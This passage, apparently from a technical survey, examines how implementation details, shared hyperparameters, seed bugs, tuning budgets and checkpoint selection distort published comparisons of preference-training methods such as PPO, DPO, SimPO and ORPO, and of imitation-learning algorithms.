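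Liu and colleagues suspect that the division by length came from pretraining code, where every text fills a window of the same length and the division only changes the scale. Removing this division stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and did not hurt math performance. Their corrected version of GRPO also drops the division by each group's standard deviation, so comparing it with ordinary GRPO does not isolate the effect of the length term. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found, using a simpler training method, that models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer responses than models trained only on correct ones, as the explanation predicts.

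Other settings can change the direction of the drift, including λ, which controls how much PPO's advantage estimates rely on the rewards received versus the value network's predictions. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the usual λ of 0.95 can favour longer responses, and that λ = 1 may favour shorter ones regardless of whether they are correct. Huang and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues used 0.95, while Xu and colleagues used 1.

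Researchers don't agree on a neutral way to average the loss. The main alternative divides the whole batch's loss by its total number of tokens, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that long responses then dominate the update. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, likewise attributes answers that kept getting longer, even on easy questions, to a token-level loss. Liu and colleagues' analysis suggests a different view, because PPO's objective gives every token equal weight. With equal weights, a long answer has a larger total effect on the update, but that effect raises the answer's probability if it was good and lowers it if it was bad. Growth in length would then depend on which long answers the reward favours.

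*Ring-Zero* also reports a recent test of something close to the unfinished-answer penalty. When the required format did not force a response to stop after its final answer, responses grew rapidly longer while the reward stayed flat. Requiring an end-of-text token after the final answer prevented this growth.

Nobody has rerun the early comparisons of DPO and PPO with the averaging corrected, so the effect of the correction is unknown. It could matter wherever a model acts as judge. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, PPO's win rate rose with the length of its summaries, so a PPO implementation that drifts towards longer answers could win more often for a reason unrelated to PPO's central idea.

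### Seventeen algorithms with the same search

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tuned 17 algorithms with the same procedure, in more than 3,500 training runs. For each algorithm, they tried three values each for the learning rate, the weight of the KL term and one setting specific to the algorithm, which makes 27 combinations. They consulted the inventors of the methods about these choices. All the runs used two-billion-parameter models, on Reddit summaries and on a dialogue task about helpful and harmless answers.

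They picked the best runs by reward and by overlap with reference texts, then measured how often each method beat the supervised starting model on 200 prompts. These are the win rates according to the larger of two judges:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO, a relative of DPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-*n* cloning | 68% | 58% |
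| PPO | 58% | 59% |

PPO ranked tenth on summaries and tied for sixth on dialogue. Its win rate was 10 or 11 points below DPO's, and that gap is probably real, since each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The order among the top methods is much less certain, and the judge was only 70% accurate. The ranking also changed between tasks. IPO tied for second on summaries, but on dialogue it barely beat the starting model and scored below it with the smaller judge.

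The study tests an online version of DPO, which collects new preferences on the policy's own responses during training, so its results do not show that the 2023 version of DPO beats PPO. The parameter β must also mean something different in the study's code, because the best DPO settings for summaries list a β of 0, which would make the standard loss constant and prevent any learning.

The search may also have been unfair to PPO, even though PPO got an equal share of it. The third PPO setting searched was the sampling temperature, with values of 1, 1.5 and 2, although Huang and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues had both used 0.7. In two of the three experiments, PPO's best learning rate was the lowest available, so an even lower one might have done better. Spangher and colleagues do not say whether their PPO penalized unfinished answers or started the value network from the reward model.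 One of the failed outputs they print, from a method they do not name, repeats "increa" over and over.

The rows for GRPO and REINFORCE may be the most informative part of the table. REINFORCE is a much older and simpler algorithm that raises the probability of responses in proportion to their reward minus a baseline, which is the reward the program expected. Like PPO, both methods use reinforcement learning to optimize a reward model, and both did about as well as DPO or better. PPO's poor result is therefore weak evidence against reinforcement learning from a reward model. It suggests a problem with the parts that PPO adds, or with how this codebase implemented or tuned them.

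### Comparisons from 2026

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared DPO with a method that optimizes a reward directly, on dialogue data and with two families of models. Each result is a win rate against the family's original instruction-following model, leaving out ties:

| Method | Starting model | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Original | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward | Original | 72.4% | 68.4% |
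| DPO | After supervised training | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | After supervised training | 73.8% | 75.9% |

With Qwen, which method scores higher depends on the starting model. Supervised training alone already scored 79.0%, so DPO added only three points, while optimizing the reward lowered the score by five. With Gemma, DPO scores higher from either starting model. The two methods were never compared directly, and more than half of the Gemma comparisons for DPO from the original model were ties, so small differences mean little. But DPO's dependence on its starting model matches what Xu and colleagues found on programming and safety.

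DPO is now the convenient baseline, as PPO once was. *DDO-RM* (2026) proposes a method that uses a reward model and tests it against DPO, which does not use one. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and says that a fair comparison would be against PPO with the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods share an optimum only under a condition that the original DPO derivation left implicit. When the condition fails, some policy has a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum, so even perfect training would lead to different policies. A gap in scores between DPO and PPO could then come from the objectives as well as the implementations.

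### Undersold, or too hard to use?

The evidence that early comparisons understated PPO's performance is strong for dialogue, where the 2023 baseline did not work, and moderate for the other two tasks. Later teams that put effort into PPO got good results, and Ivison and colleagues found that it had a small advantage over DPO when they matched the data and tuned both methods. Those teams wanted PPO to work, just as the inventors of DPO wanted their method to, and Xu and colleagues' DPO runs suggest that the imbalance of effort had shifted from favoring DPO to favoring PPO.

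A defender of DPO can answer that PPO's need for so many implementation details counts against it. Most users will not find all 25, and their PPO will resemble the weak baselines more than the strong ones. PPO also takes longer to train. Ivison and colleagues needed about three days for PPO, plus ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Their PPO runs sometimes collapsed when training continued beyond one pass through the prompts. With a newer starting model, Llama 3, changing the mix of prompts lowered PPO's average score from 65.8 to 58.9, below DPO's 64.1.

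This is a good argument about which method to use with limited time, and the evidence supports it for ordinary dialogue, but it is weaker as an argument about the ideas behind the methods. Some of PPO's details need to be implemented only once, since a library can provide a separate padding token and a penalty for unfinished answers to every user. Others, such as the KL weight and the batch size, need tuning for each new task, and those do count against PPO. DPO has fewer such details, but it needs a reference policy close to its data and fails badly without one.

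The comparison also mixes the effects of the loss function and the source of the training responses. PPO trains on responses from the current policy, while ordinary DPO trains on a fixed dataset. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, iterated DPO, which used fresh responses labeled by the reward model, closed about 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. Much of PPO's advantage on that task therefore probably came from the fresh responses and the reward model's labels. On the programming problems, however, iterated DPO performed worse than the model it started from, despite having fresh responses and nearly perfect labels.

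## Do the variants of DPO differ once they share a codebase?

The variants of DPO are much more similar to one another than DPO is to PPO. Most change only the loss, which is a few lines of code, so running them all in one program should show whether any of the new losses is better. Two large studies published in 2026 did this, and both found fewer clear wins over DPO than the papers that introduced the variants reported, although one also encountered a confounder that sharing code does not remove.

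### What the losses change

Let Δ = *h*(*y<sub>w</sub>*) − *h*(*y<sub>l</sub>*), where *h*(*y*) is again the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probability of a response. Let *a*(*y*) be the policy's average log-probability per token, so that a response of |*y*| tokens has $a(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$. For one pair of responses, the losses are:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
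| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | $\big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-m\big)$ |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | $-a(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(o(y_w)-o(y_l)\big)$ |

In ORPO, $o(y)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ with $p=e^{a(y)}$, the log-odds of the response's average token probability.

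DPO's loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so minimizing it always favors a wider gap between the two responses. IPO's loss is lowest when Δ reaches a target, which is 5 for β = 0.1, and rises again if Δ goes past it.

SimPO drops the reference policy, which saves memory. Without a reference, the total log-probability of a response would mostly reflect its length. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 100-token response totals −50 and a 200-token response totals −100, although both are equally likely per token. SimPO therefore divides the total by the response's length. It also requires the preferred response's score to exceed the other's by a margin *m*.

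Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argued in *SimPO* that average log-probability fits how models generate text better than DPO's ratio does. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. When they removed length normalization from SimPO, the model produced longer and worse responses.

ORPO has no reference policy either, and it needs no β and no separate round of supervised training. The first term of its loss is ordinary supervised learning on the preferred response, and the second, weighted by λ, raises the odds of that response relative to the rejected one.

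As *RainbowPO* (2024) points out, SimPO drops the reference policy, normalizes for length and adds a margin, and the first two changes had each appeared in earlier methods. A win for SimPO over DPO therefore can't be credited to any one of the three. Meng and colleagues reported large gains for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo and the win rate is corrected for length. SimPO's win rate was 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO, 14.7% for ORPO and 11.8% for IPO.

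Length normalization also changes what β means. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens and are equally likely under the reference policy, while under the trained policy the preferred one's log-probability is higher by 0.1 per token. DPO sums over tokens, so Δ is 10, and with β = 0.1 the number inside σ is 1. SimPO averages over tokens, so the same β gives 0.01, and it would take β = 10 to reach 1. Equivalent β values differ by a factor of roughly the response length, so using the same β for both methods gives them very different settings.

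### Giving every loss the same stages

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses in one program. They began with a difference that has nothing to do with preferences. DPO starts from a model that has already had supervised training, while ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, start from the raw pretrained model and do both jobs at once. The researchers gave these two methods a separate supervised stage on the same data and then trained with the preference term alone. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AlpacaEval 2 win rates were:

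| | ORPO | ASFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, as published | 14.8% | 14.5% | – |
| Supervised stage, then the full published loss | 13.4% | 11.4% | – |
| Supervised stage, then the preference term alone | 24.1% | 16.4% | 23.4% |

ORPO went from nearly nine points behind DPO to level with it. The middle row shows that the gain appeared only when the supervised term was also removed from the second stage, which rules out the simplest explanation, that more supervised training helps any method. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder questions, ORPO gained almost seven points from the change but stayed slightly behind DPO.

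The next step was to multiply the log-odds in ORPO and ASFT by a β, as DPO does with its log-ratio. The published versions are equivalent to setting β = 1. Tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points on Reddit summaries and 3.5 on AlpacaEval 2. ASFT's win rate rose by 43.4 and 8.3 points, respectively. A paper that tested ASFT as published on the summaries would therefore have reported very poor results, mostly because the published method omits β.

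With the stages matched, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned all eight losses, trying at least six values of β for each and usually three or four learning rates. The searches varied. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, they tried only one learning rate for SimPO, taken from earlier work on the same data. Most of the tuned losses were hard to tell apart on summarization, the easiest task, where seven won between 90% and 93% of the comparisons and ASFT won 87%.

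The rankings also changed. IPO had scored far below SimPO and DPO on Mistral in Meng and colleagues' table. It now had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score of all eight methods on a Mistral model of the same size, trained on the same two public datasets. SimPO still did best on Arena-Hard.

The distinction between pairwise and pointwise losses did matter. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, which means they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. ASFT and three relatives of DPO (APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO) are pointwise, which means they separately push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down. On Arena-Hard with the larger Llama, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0% and 21.5% and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. This split gave the largest gap of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so the one-sided p-value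 is 1/70, or 0.014. The pattern was mixed on a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

The eight main methods differ in more than whether their loss is pairwise or pointwise, so a cleaner test puts the same scoring formula into both kinds of loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with two further formulas on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers instead of a judge. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first formula averaged 31.6% over six benchmarks in its pairwise version and 29.2% in its pointwise version, and the second averaged 28.4% and 27.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gaps shrank to about 0.3 points, which is within the noise. The evidence for the distinction is therefore good, but its effect is small compared with that of preference training itself. On the 14-billion-parameter model, supervised training alone scored 24.0%, while the eight main methods scored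 between 30.8% and 32.8%.

Their explanation is that a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to shift both scores for a prompt up or down together, which doesn't affect the ranking. This should matter only at intermediate difficulty, because a model with capacity to spare can learn both the shift and the ranking, and one that is far too small can learn neither. Nobody can say in advance which tasks are intermediate, so the pattern on the language models is weak evidence for this explanation. A toy experiment with networks of one to eight hidden units supports it better. When some prompts had higher scores overall, a clear gap between the two kinds of loss appeared at three units and closed above four. Without such prompts, there was no gap at any size.

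Length normalization, by contrast, produced no consistent advantage. SimPO and ORPO use it, while DPO and IPO do not. SimPO and ORPO scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard with the larger Llama, but the error ranges overlapped. SimPO also had the lowest mathematics score of the four at both model sizes.

### Twenty losses and no winner

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, built a framework with 51 training algorithms that share everything except the loss, and compared about two dozen of them in roughly 240 runs. All the runs started from Qwen 2.5 models that could already follow instructions. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the main score was accuracy on 1,319 GSM8K problems held out for testing:

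| | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised training | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO, which learns from single rated answers | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| A version of GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

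Of the five methods trained on fixed data, SimPO was the worst at every model size up to 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Li concludes that rankings from small models do not predict rankings for larger ones.

Li also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 losses, using five seeds for each. None was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. These results support using ordinary DPO instead of inventing more losses.

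The differences nearly vanished on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the main methods' scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. At an accuracy of about 27%, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is 0.6 points, so SimPO's rise from last place on GSM8K to second on MATH is within the noise. On three tests of general reasoning, the scores spanned 0.47 points, and the starting model's score fell within that range. Li takes these small differences as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters only on the kind of task used for training. But if training leaves a score unchanged, that score can't be used to rank training methods, just as a benchmark on which a zero reward does well can't be used to rank reward learning methods.

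### How big a win would have counted?

With 19 losses to compare against DPO, Li divided the usual 5% threshold by 19 and called a difference significant only if p was below 0.0026. DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If a rival's runs vary as much, the gap between the two averages must exceed

$$4.30\times2.27\times\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15}\approx6.2\text{ points}$$

where 4.30 is the critical value of the *t*-test for that threshold and ten runs in total. Even a loss that was truly 6.2 points better than DPO would pass only about half the time.

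Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but by the same arithmetic, that would take about 150 runs per loss. The absence of a winner is therefore very weak evidence against differences of one to five points, the size that most papers on new losses report.

The averages also suggest that the 20 losses are not all equivalent. Eleven of the 19 rivals scored higher than DPO. ORPO led by 4.1 points (p = 0.013) and a loss called DPOP by 3.9 (p = 0.019). Either lead would have been significant in a paper that tested only that loss. Some of these leads are probably luck, since the best of 19 will usually look good by chance. The result for IPO is more informative because Li tested it in two experiments. It beat DPO by 2.6 points in this experiment and by 3.2 in the main one, where all three of its runs scored above all three of DPO's. IPO is probably a little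 better than DPO on GSM8K with these settings.

### Runs that were copies of one another

The standard deviations are also flawed, because changing the seed did not change the order of the training data as it should have. The component of Li's framework that sets this order never received the seed and always used 0, so runs that were supposed to be independent were exact copies. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored 51.18% with all three seeds.

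Li found the fault after the main runs, fixed it and retrained the five fixed-data methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three real seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.1%. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to 36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1% across the three seeds. The order of the five methods stayed the same.

Li repeated only some of the runs at 3 billion parameters. The table of corrected results has two runs for DPO and one each for supervised training, KTO and SimPO. The first-seed scores for DPO and SimPO match the original scores to the last digit. Every score for that seed changed at 1.5 billion parameters, so these two may be from the old runs. Li did not repeat the runs at 0.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the tables still show a spread of ±0.0 for several of them.

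Variation between seeds weakens the headline result, SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters. That lead comes from one effective run of each method, and at 1.5 billion parameters, changing only the seed changed SimPO's score by up to four points.

It is also unclear what happened in the experiment with 20 losses. For 12 of them, Li reports that the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, a sign of the same fault. If the five models were identical, they should have given identical answers, because the program always picked the most likely next token. But the table lists a spread of at least 0.6 points for every loss, and Li does not explain the contradiction.

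This doubt also affects the calculation above, because DPO's standard deviation in the corrected runs of the main experiment was only about 0.75 points by the same formula. If that figure is right, a loss with the same standard deviation needs to lead DPO by only about two points to count as better, and ORPO and IPO both lead by more than that. Whether any loss beat DPO therefore depends on which of Li's two noise estimates is right.

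### SimPO at a twentieth of its recommended β

Li writes that the 20 losses ran with the default settings their inventors had published, but the settings listed for SimPO are β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a margin between 0.5 and 1.5, and the PyTorch documentation lists 2.0 as the default β. A β of 0.1 is a common choice for DPO. Li lists these settings only for the main experiment, but probably used the same values in both experiments, because SimPO's averages are so close (38.7% and 38.2%).

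The low β makes the margin impossible to reach, because the gap in average log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses has to exceed *m*/β. That threshold is between 0.2 and 0.75 per token with the recommended settings, but 5 with Li's. A gap of 5 would make the preferred response's typical token about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's.

As a result, the loss hardly distinguishes between pairs that the model already ranks correctly and pairs that it gets wrong. The strength of the push on a pair is $\sigma(m-\beta g)$, where *g* is the gap in average log-probability:

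| | *g* = −1 (ranked wrongly) | *g* = 1 (ranked correctly) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2, *m* = 1 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| β = 0.1, *m* = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The recommended settings concentrate training on the examples the model gets wrong, while training with Li's settings keeps adjusting the model almost equally for every example, and SimPO has no reference policy to limit how far the model moves. Meng and colleagues relied partly on varied training data to keep the model from forgetting what it knew, but Li's data were all school mathematics. This could well be why SimPO scored below the starting model at 3 billion parameters, though nobody has tested this by rerunning the experiment with a higher β.

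Evidence from a similar task supports the same conclusion. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the best β was 20, the highest they tried and 200 times Li's value. Even with that β, SimPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K, below DPO's 83.0%. This does not support the idea that SimPO overtakes DPO at this size, but it does not refute Li's result either, because Gorbatovski and colleagues started from the plain pretrained model and used different training data.

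The scoring rule matters as well. Li's main score counts an answer only if it appears in exactly the required format. A looser rule, which looks for the answer anywhere in the response, gives a different order at 7 billion parameters:

| | Required format | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Supervised training | 76.4% | 80.3% |

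SimPO drops from first to fourth. Formatting contributes to the reversal, as Li acknowledges, and may account for most of it. Formatting also explains the dip at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model scores 10.7% under the strict scoring rule and 62.9% under the loose one. Some of the roughly 50 points that Li attributes to model size are therefore due to formatting.

### The same number is not the same setting

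A loss can depend on its constants more than on its formula. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, proposed several losses for data that record how much better the preferred response is, as well as which one it is. (One is called RDPO, but it is not the loss of that name on Li's list.) If *g* is now the gap between the two responses' ratings, the loss of their method ML-RDPO is

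$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\frac{(g-\beta\Delta)^2}{2V}$$

The first term is DPO's. The second pulls βΔ towards the rating gap, and *V* expresses how noisy the user believes the ratings to be. They kept β at 0.1 and the learning rate fixed, and varied one constant in each method on a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr. The AlpacaEval win rates, with standard errors of up to 1.5 points, were:

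| ML-RDPO | Win rate | RDPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* = 1 | 2.4% | β₁ = 1 | 11.7% |
| *V* = 1/10 | 17.7% | β₁ = 1/10 | 23.4% |
| *V* = 1/50 | 19.1% | β₁ = 1/40 | 17.8% |
| *V* = 1/100 | 23.5% | β₁ = 1/100 | 16.0% |
| *V* = 1/200 | 19.6% | β₁ = 1/125 | 15.2% |

The model scored 15.1% before any preference training. Training it with ML-RDPO at *V* = 1, which looks like a neutral choice, nearly ruins it, but *V* = 1/100 with the same loss, code and data gives one of the best results in the paper. Someone who ran a large comparison with every constant set to 1 would have concluded that ML-RDPO does not work.

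β behaves in much the same way across losses. These are the best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found:

| | Llama, 8 billion, chat | Mistral, 7 billion, chat | Qwen, 7 billion, mathematics | Qwen, 14 billion, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| SimPO | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

SimPO's best β is between 200 and 400 times DPO's in every column. This is about the ratio expected for responses of a few hundred tokens, because SimPO divides the log-probability by response length. ORPO's best β shows no such pattern. No single β suits all four losses in any column, and a β that suits one loss on chat can be wrong for the same loss on mathematics.

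Sharing a codebase removes the differences in data handling, optimizer and scoring that confound most comparisons. Sharing hyperparameters can put a new confounder in their place. Let $\mu(A,s)$ be the average score of loss *A* with setting *s*. A study with one shared setting measures the left side of this line, while a claim that one loss is better than another usually concerns the right side:

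$$\mu(A,s)-\mu(B,s)\qquad\text{versus}\qquad\max_{s}\mu(A,s)-\max_{s'}\mu(B,s')$$

Using one setting for every loss favours the loss that setting was chosen for. β = 0.1 favours DPO, which is the worst direction for the bias in a comparison of DPO with its rivals, because it makes the old method look hard to beat. In papers that propose a method, the bias usually favours the new method. Viano and colleagues tried five values of the new constant in each of their two main methods on Zephyr but ran most of the rival methods at β = 0.1, apparently including SimPO, which is not among the exceptions they list.

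Fixed settings can make a ranking appear to depend on model size. Viano and colleagues retuned their baselines for models of 1.7 billion parameters and below, because the best settings could be very different from those at 7 or 8 billion. The best β₁ for RDPO fell from 0.1 to 0.005. If the best settings change with size but a study keeps them fixed, each loss will do well at the sizes where the fixed values happen to suit it. Li used the same β and learning rate from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the reversal between SimPO and the others could arise this way even if no loss had a real advantage at any size.

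Li argues in defence that most people use default settings, and that tuning 20 losses separately would require too many runs. The first point is fair, and a comparison of methods at their default settings would be useful, but it has to use each method's actual defaults. The second is hard to reconcile with the compute Li reports. The 100 runs with 20 losses took about 30 hours of GPU time at roughly $3 an hour, so trying five values of β for every loss, with all five seeds, would have cost around $450 in training.

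When methods are tuned separately, it is hard to decide how much tuning each should get. Even the equal searches that Spangher and colleagues ran may have been unfair to PPO.

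## How do tuning, random seeds and scoring choose the winner?

Of two equally good methods in the same codebase, one can win simply because its inventors tried more settings. Suppose each method's score varies normally across reasonable settings, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A researcher tries 20 random settings for the new method and reports the best, but runs the baseline only once. The expected best score depends on the number of tries:

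| Tries | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |
| Expected best score | 60 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 78.7 | 85.1 |

The new method leads by about 19 points on average. It wins 20 times in 21, because it has 20 of the 21 runs and each run is equally likely to be the best. Even a baseline that was truly 10 points better would lose on average. Giving the baseline five runs cuts the expected lead to about 7 points, but the new method still wins four times in five.

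Part of the winning score may also be luck. If chance differences between runs account for half of the variance, rerunning the best setting with a new seed gives 69.3 on average instead of 78.7. New seeds therefore remove some of the lead, but not the part that comes from the wider search. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving every method, including the baselines, the same tuning budget.

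The 95th percentile that Orsini and colleagues reported is another way to compare methods fairly because, unlike a maximum, it does not tend to rise as researchers train more agents. The best of 13 random settings has about an even chance of exceeding that percentile, since all 13 score below it with probability 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51.

### Tuning without a reward

An equal budget does not help with the other difficulty in tuning a reward learner, that the true reward is supposed to be unknown. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, point out that a user who had this reward could train on it directly and would not need imitation. They tested four substitutes that a real user could compute:

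| Substitute | What it measures | How well it chose settings |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | Squared difference between the agent's and the expert's actions in the demonstrated states | Reached 75% of the expert's score in some cases |
| State divergence | How far the agent's visited states would have to move to match the expert's (a Wasserstein distance) | Best for every algorithm |
| Random network distillation | How unfamiliar the agent's states are to a network trained on the expert's | Good on walking robots, worse on robot-hand tasks |
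| Imitation return | Total learned reward | Usually worse than action error |

One study trained behavioral cloning, adversarial imitation and the non-adversarial PWIL on five walking or running robots and four robot-hand tasks. For each algorithm and task, it drew 100 random hyperparameter settings and trained an agent with each setting on each of five splits of the demonstrations. It then simulated 100 practitioners, who each saw 25 of the settings and picked one using either the true return or a substitute for it.

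Choosing both the algorithm and its settings by state divergence gave an average return close to the expert's on both groups of tasks. This is encouraging, but the demonstrations came from trained agents, and state divergence is harder to define when the observations are images. On the hand tasks, each algorithm did much worse when its settings were chosen using a substitute for the true return rather than the true return itself. Published scores on such tasks can therefore greatly overstate the return a user would get without a reward.

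The substitute metric can also affect which algorithm wins. An appendix to *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* shows that the models with the lowest action error came from BC, although they were clearly not the best models. BC trains on that error, so using it to compare algorithms favours BC. State divergence might similarly favour PWIL, which minimizes a bound on a closely related distance.

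Another option is to tune on a task that has a known reward and reuse the settings elsewhere. Hussenot and colleagues published the results for every pair of tasks. In this table, 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert, and the last three columns average the results of tuning on each of the other four robots:

| Robot | BC, tuned on this robot | Adversarial, same | PWIL, same | BC, tuned on another robot | Adversarial, same | PWIL, same |
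|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.55 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Hopper | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Walker | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.78 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

When settings are tuned on each robot using the true return, adversarial imitation beats BC by 0.30 and nearly ties with PWIL. When settings are borrowed from another robot, it only matches BC and scores 0.20 below PWIL. Its search included three reward formulas and the option of an absorbing state, so a setting that suited one robot could easily be wrong for another. The scores on the left also benefit from luck, because the same runs were used to choose the settings and to score them. Scores above 1 are a sign of this, since a method that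 copies the expert would not be expected to beat it.

Researchers still tune on the true reward. *SynIL* (2026), which learns from imperfect demonstrations, reports hand-tuning one constant in its reward-learning step for the highest correlation with the true reward. Users often do have some measure of success to tune on, such as a person watching the robot, but that person can judge a few dozen trials, far short of the thousands of agents a simulator can score.

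### Which checkpoint counts?

Even with the settings fixed, a training run produces many saved versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and somebody has to choose one. In supervised learning the usual choice is the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the error on held-out data. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared this rule with running each checkpoint 50 times in simulation and keeping the most successful. For a version of BC with memory, trained with 30% of the human demonstrations held out, the success rates over three seeds were:

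| Checkpoint chosen by | Fitting a square nut on a rod | Moving a hammer with two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Best success in trials | 80.7% | 64.0% |
| Lowest validation loss | 2.7% | 0.7% |

In their experiments, validation loss was usually lowest between epochs 100 and 300 of a 2,000-epoch run, while success kept rising long after that. Choosing checkpoints by validation loss would have made it seem that this method hardly works.

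Picking the best checkpoint by trials overstates a method's success rate. Mandlekar and colleagues tested about 40 checkpoints per run and reported the highest success rate. If every checkpoint had a true success rate of 70%, the best of 40 would score about 83% by luck. Averaging over three seeds does not remove this bias, because the scores being averaged are already maximums. The bias is small for a method that nearly always succeeds and larger for one whose success rate varies between checkpoints, so it can affect a ranking even when every method follows the same rule.

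Taking a maximum distorts a comparison more when only one method benefits from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from ordinary reinforcement learning. An algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, on Atari games, but CURL's scores came from a protocol that involved taking a maximum. Under the same protocol, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result.

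More recent work on a real robot confirms the warning about validation loss. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a small arm and drop it in a basket, then compared 82 checkpoints over 930 trials. Cowling also measured each policy's error, meaning how far its actions were from those in 25 held-out demonstrations. Within each kind of policy, lower error went with more success, but only about as strongly as the number of training demonstrations would predict. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds, the error did not predict which would do better.

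Across kinds of policy, lower error went with lower success. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, because it almost never moved from its starting pose. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, since the person demonstrating always moved. Some policies were scored over longer stretches of action than others, which explains part of the reversal. But two policies scored over the same stretch had nearly equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, and succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials. When Cowling counted only the trials in which the arm started moving, the rates were 71% and 73%.

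Idle time in the demonstrations, an implementation detail, had a large effect on the failure to start. When Cowling cut the idle seconds from the beginning of each demonstration and retrained some of the policies, success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. A paper that gave the trimmed data to only one of two policies could easily have credited the gain to the policy.

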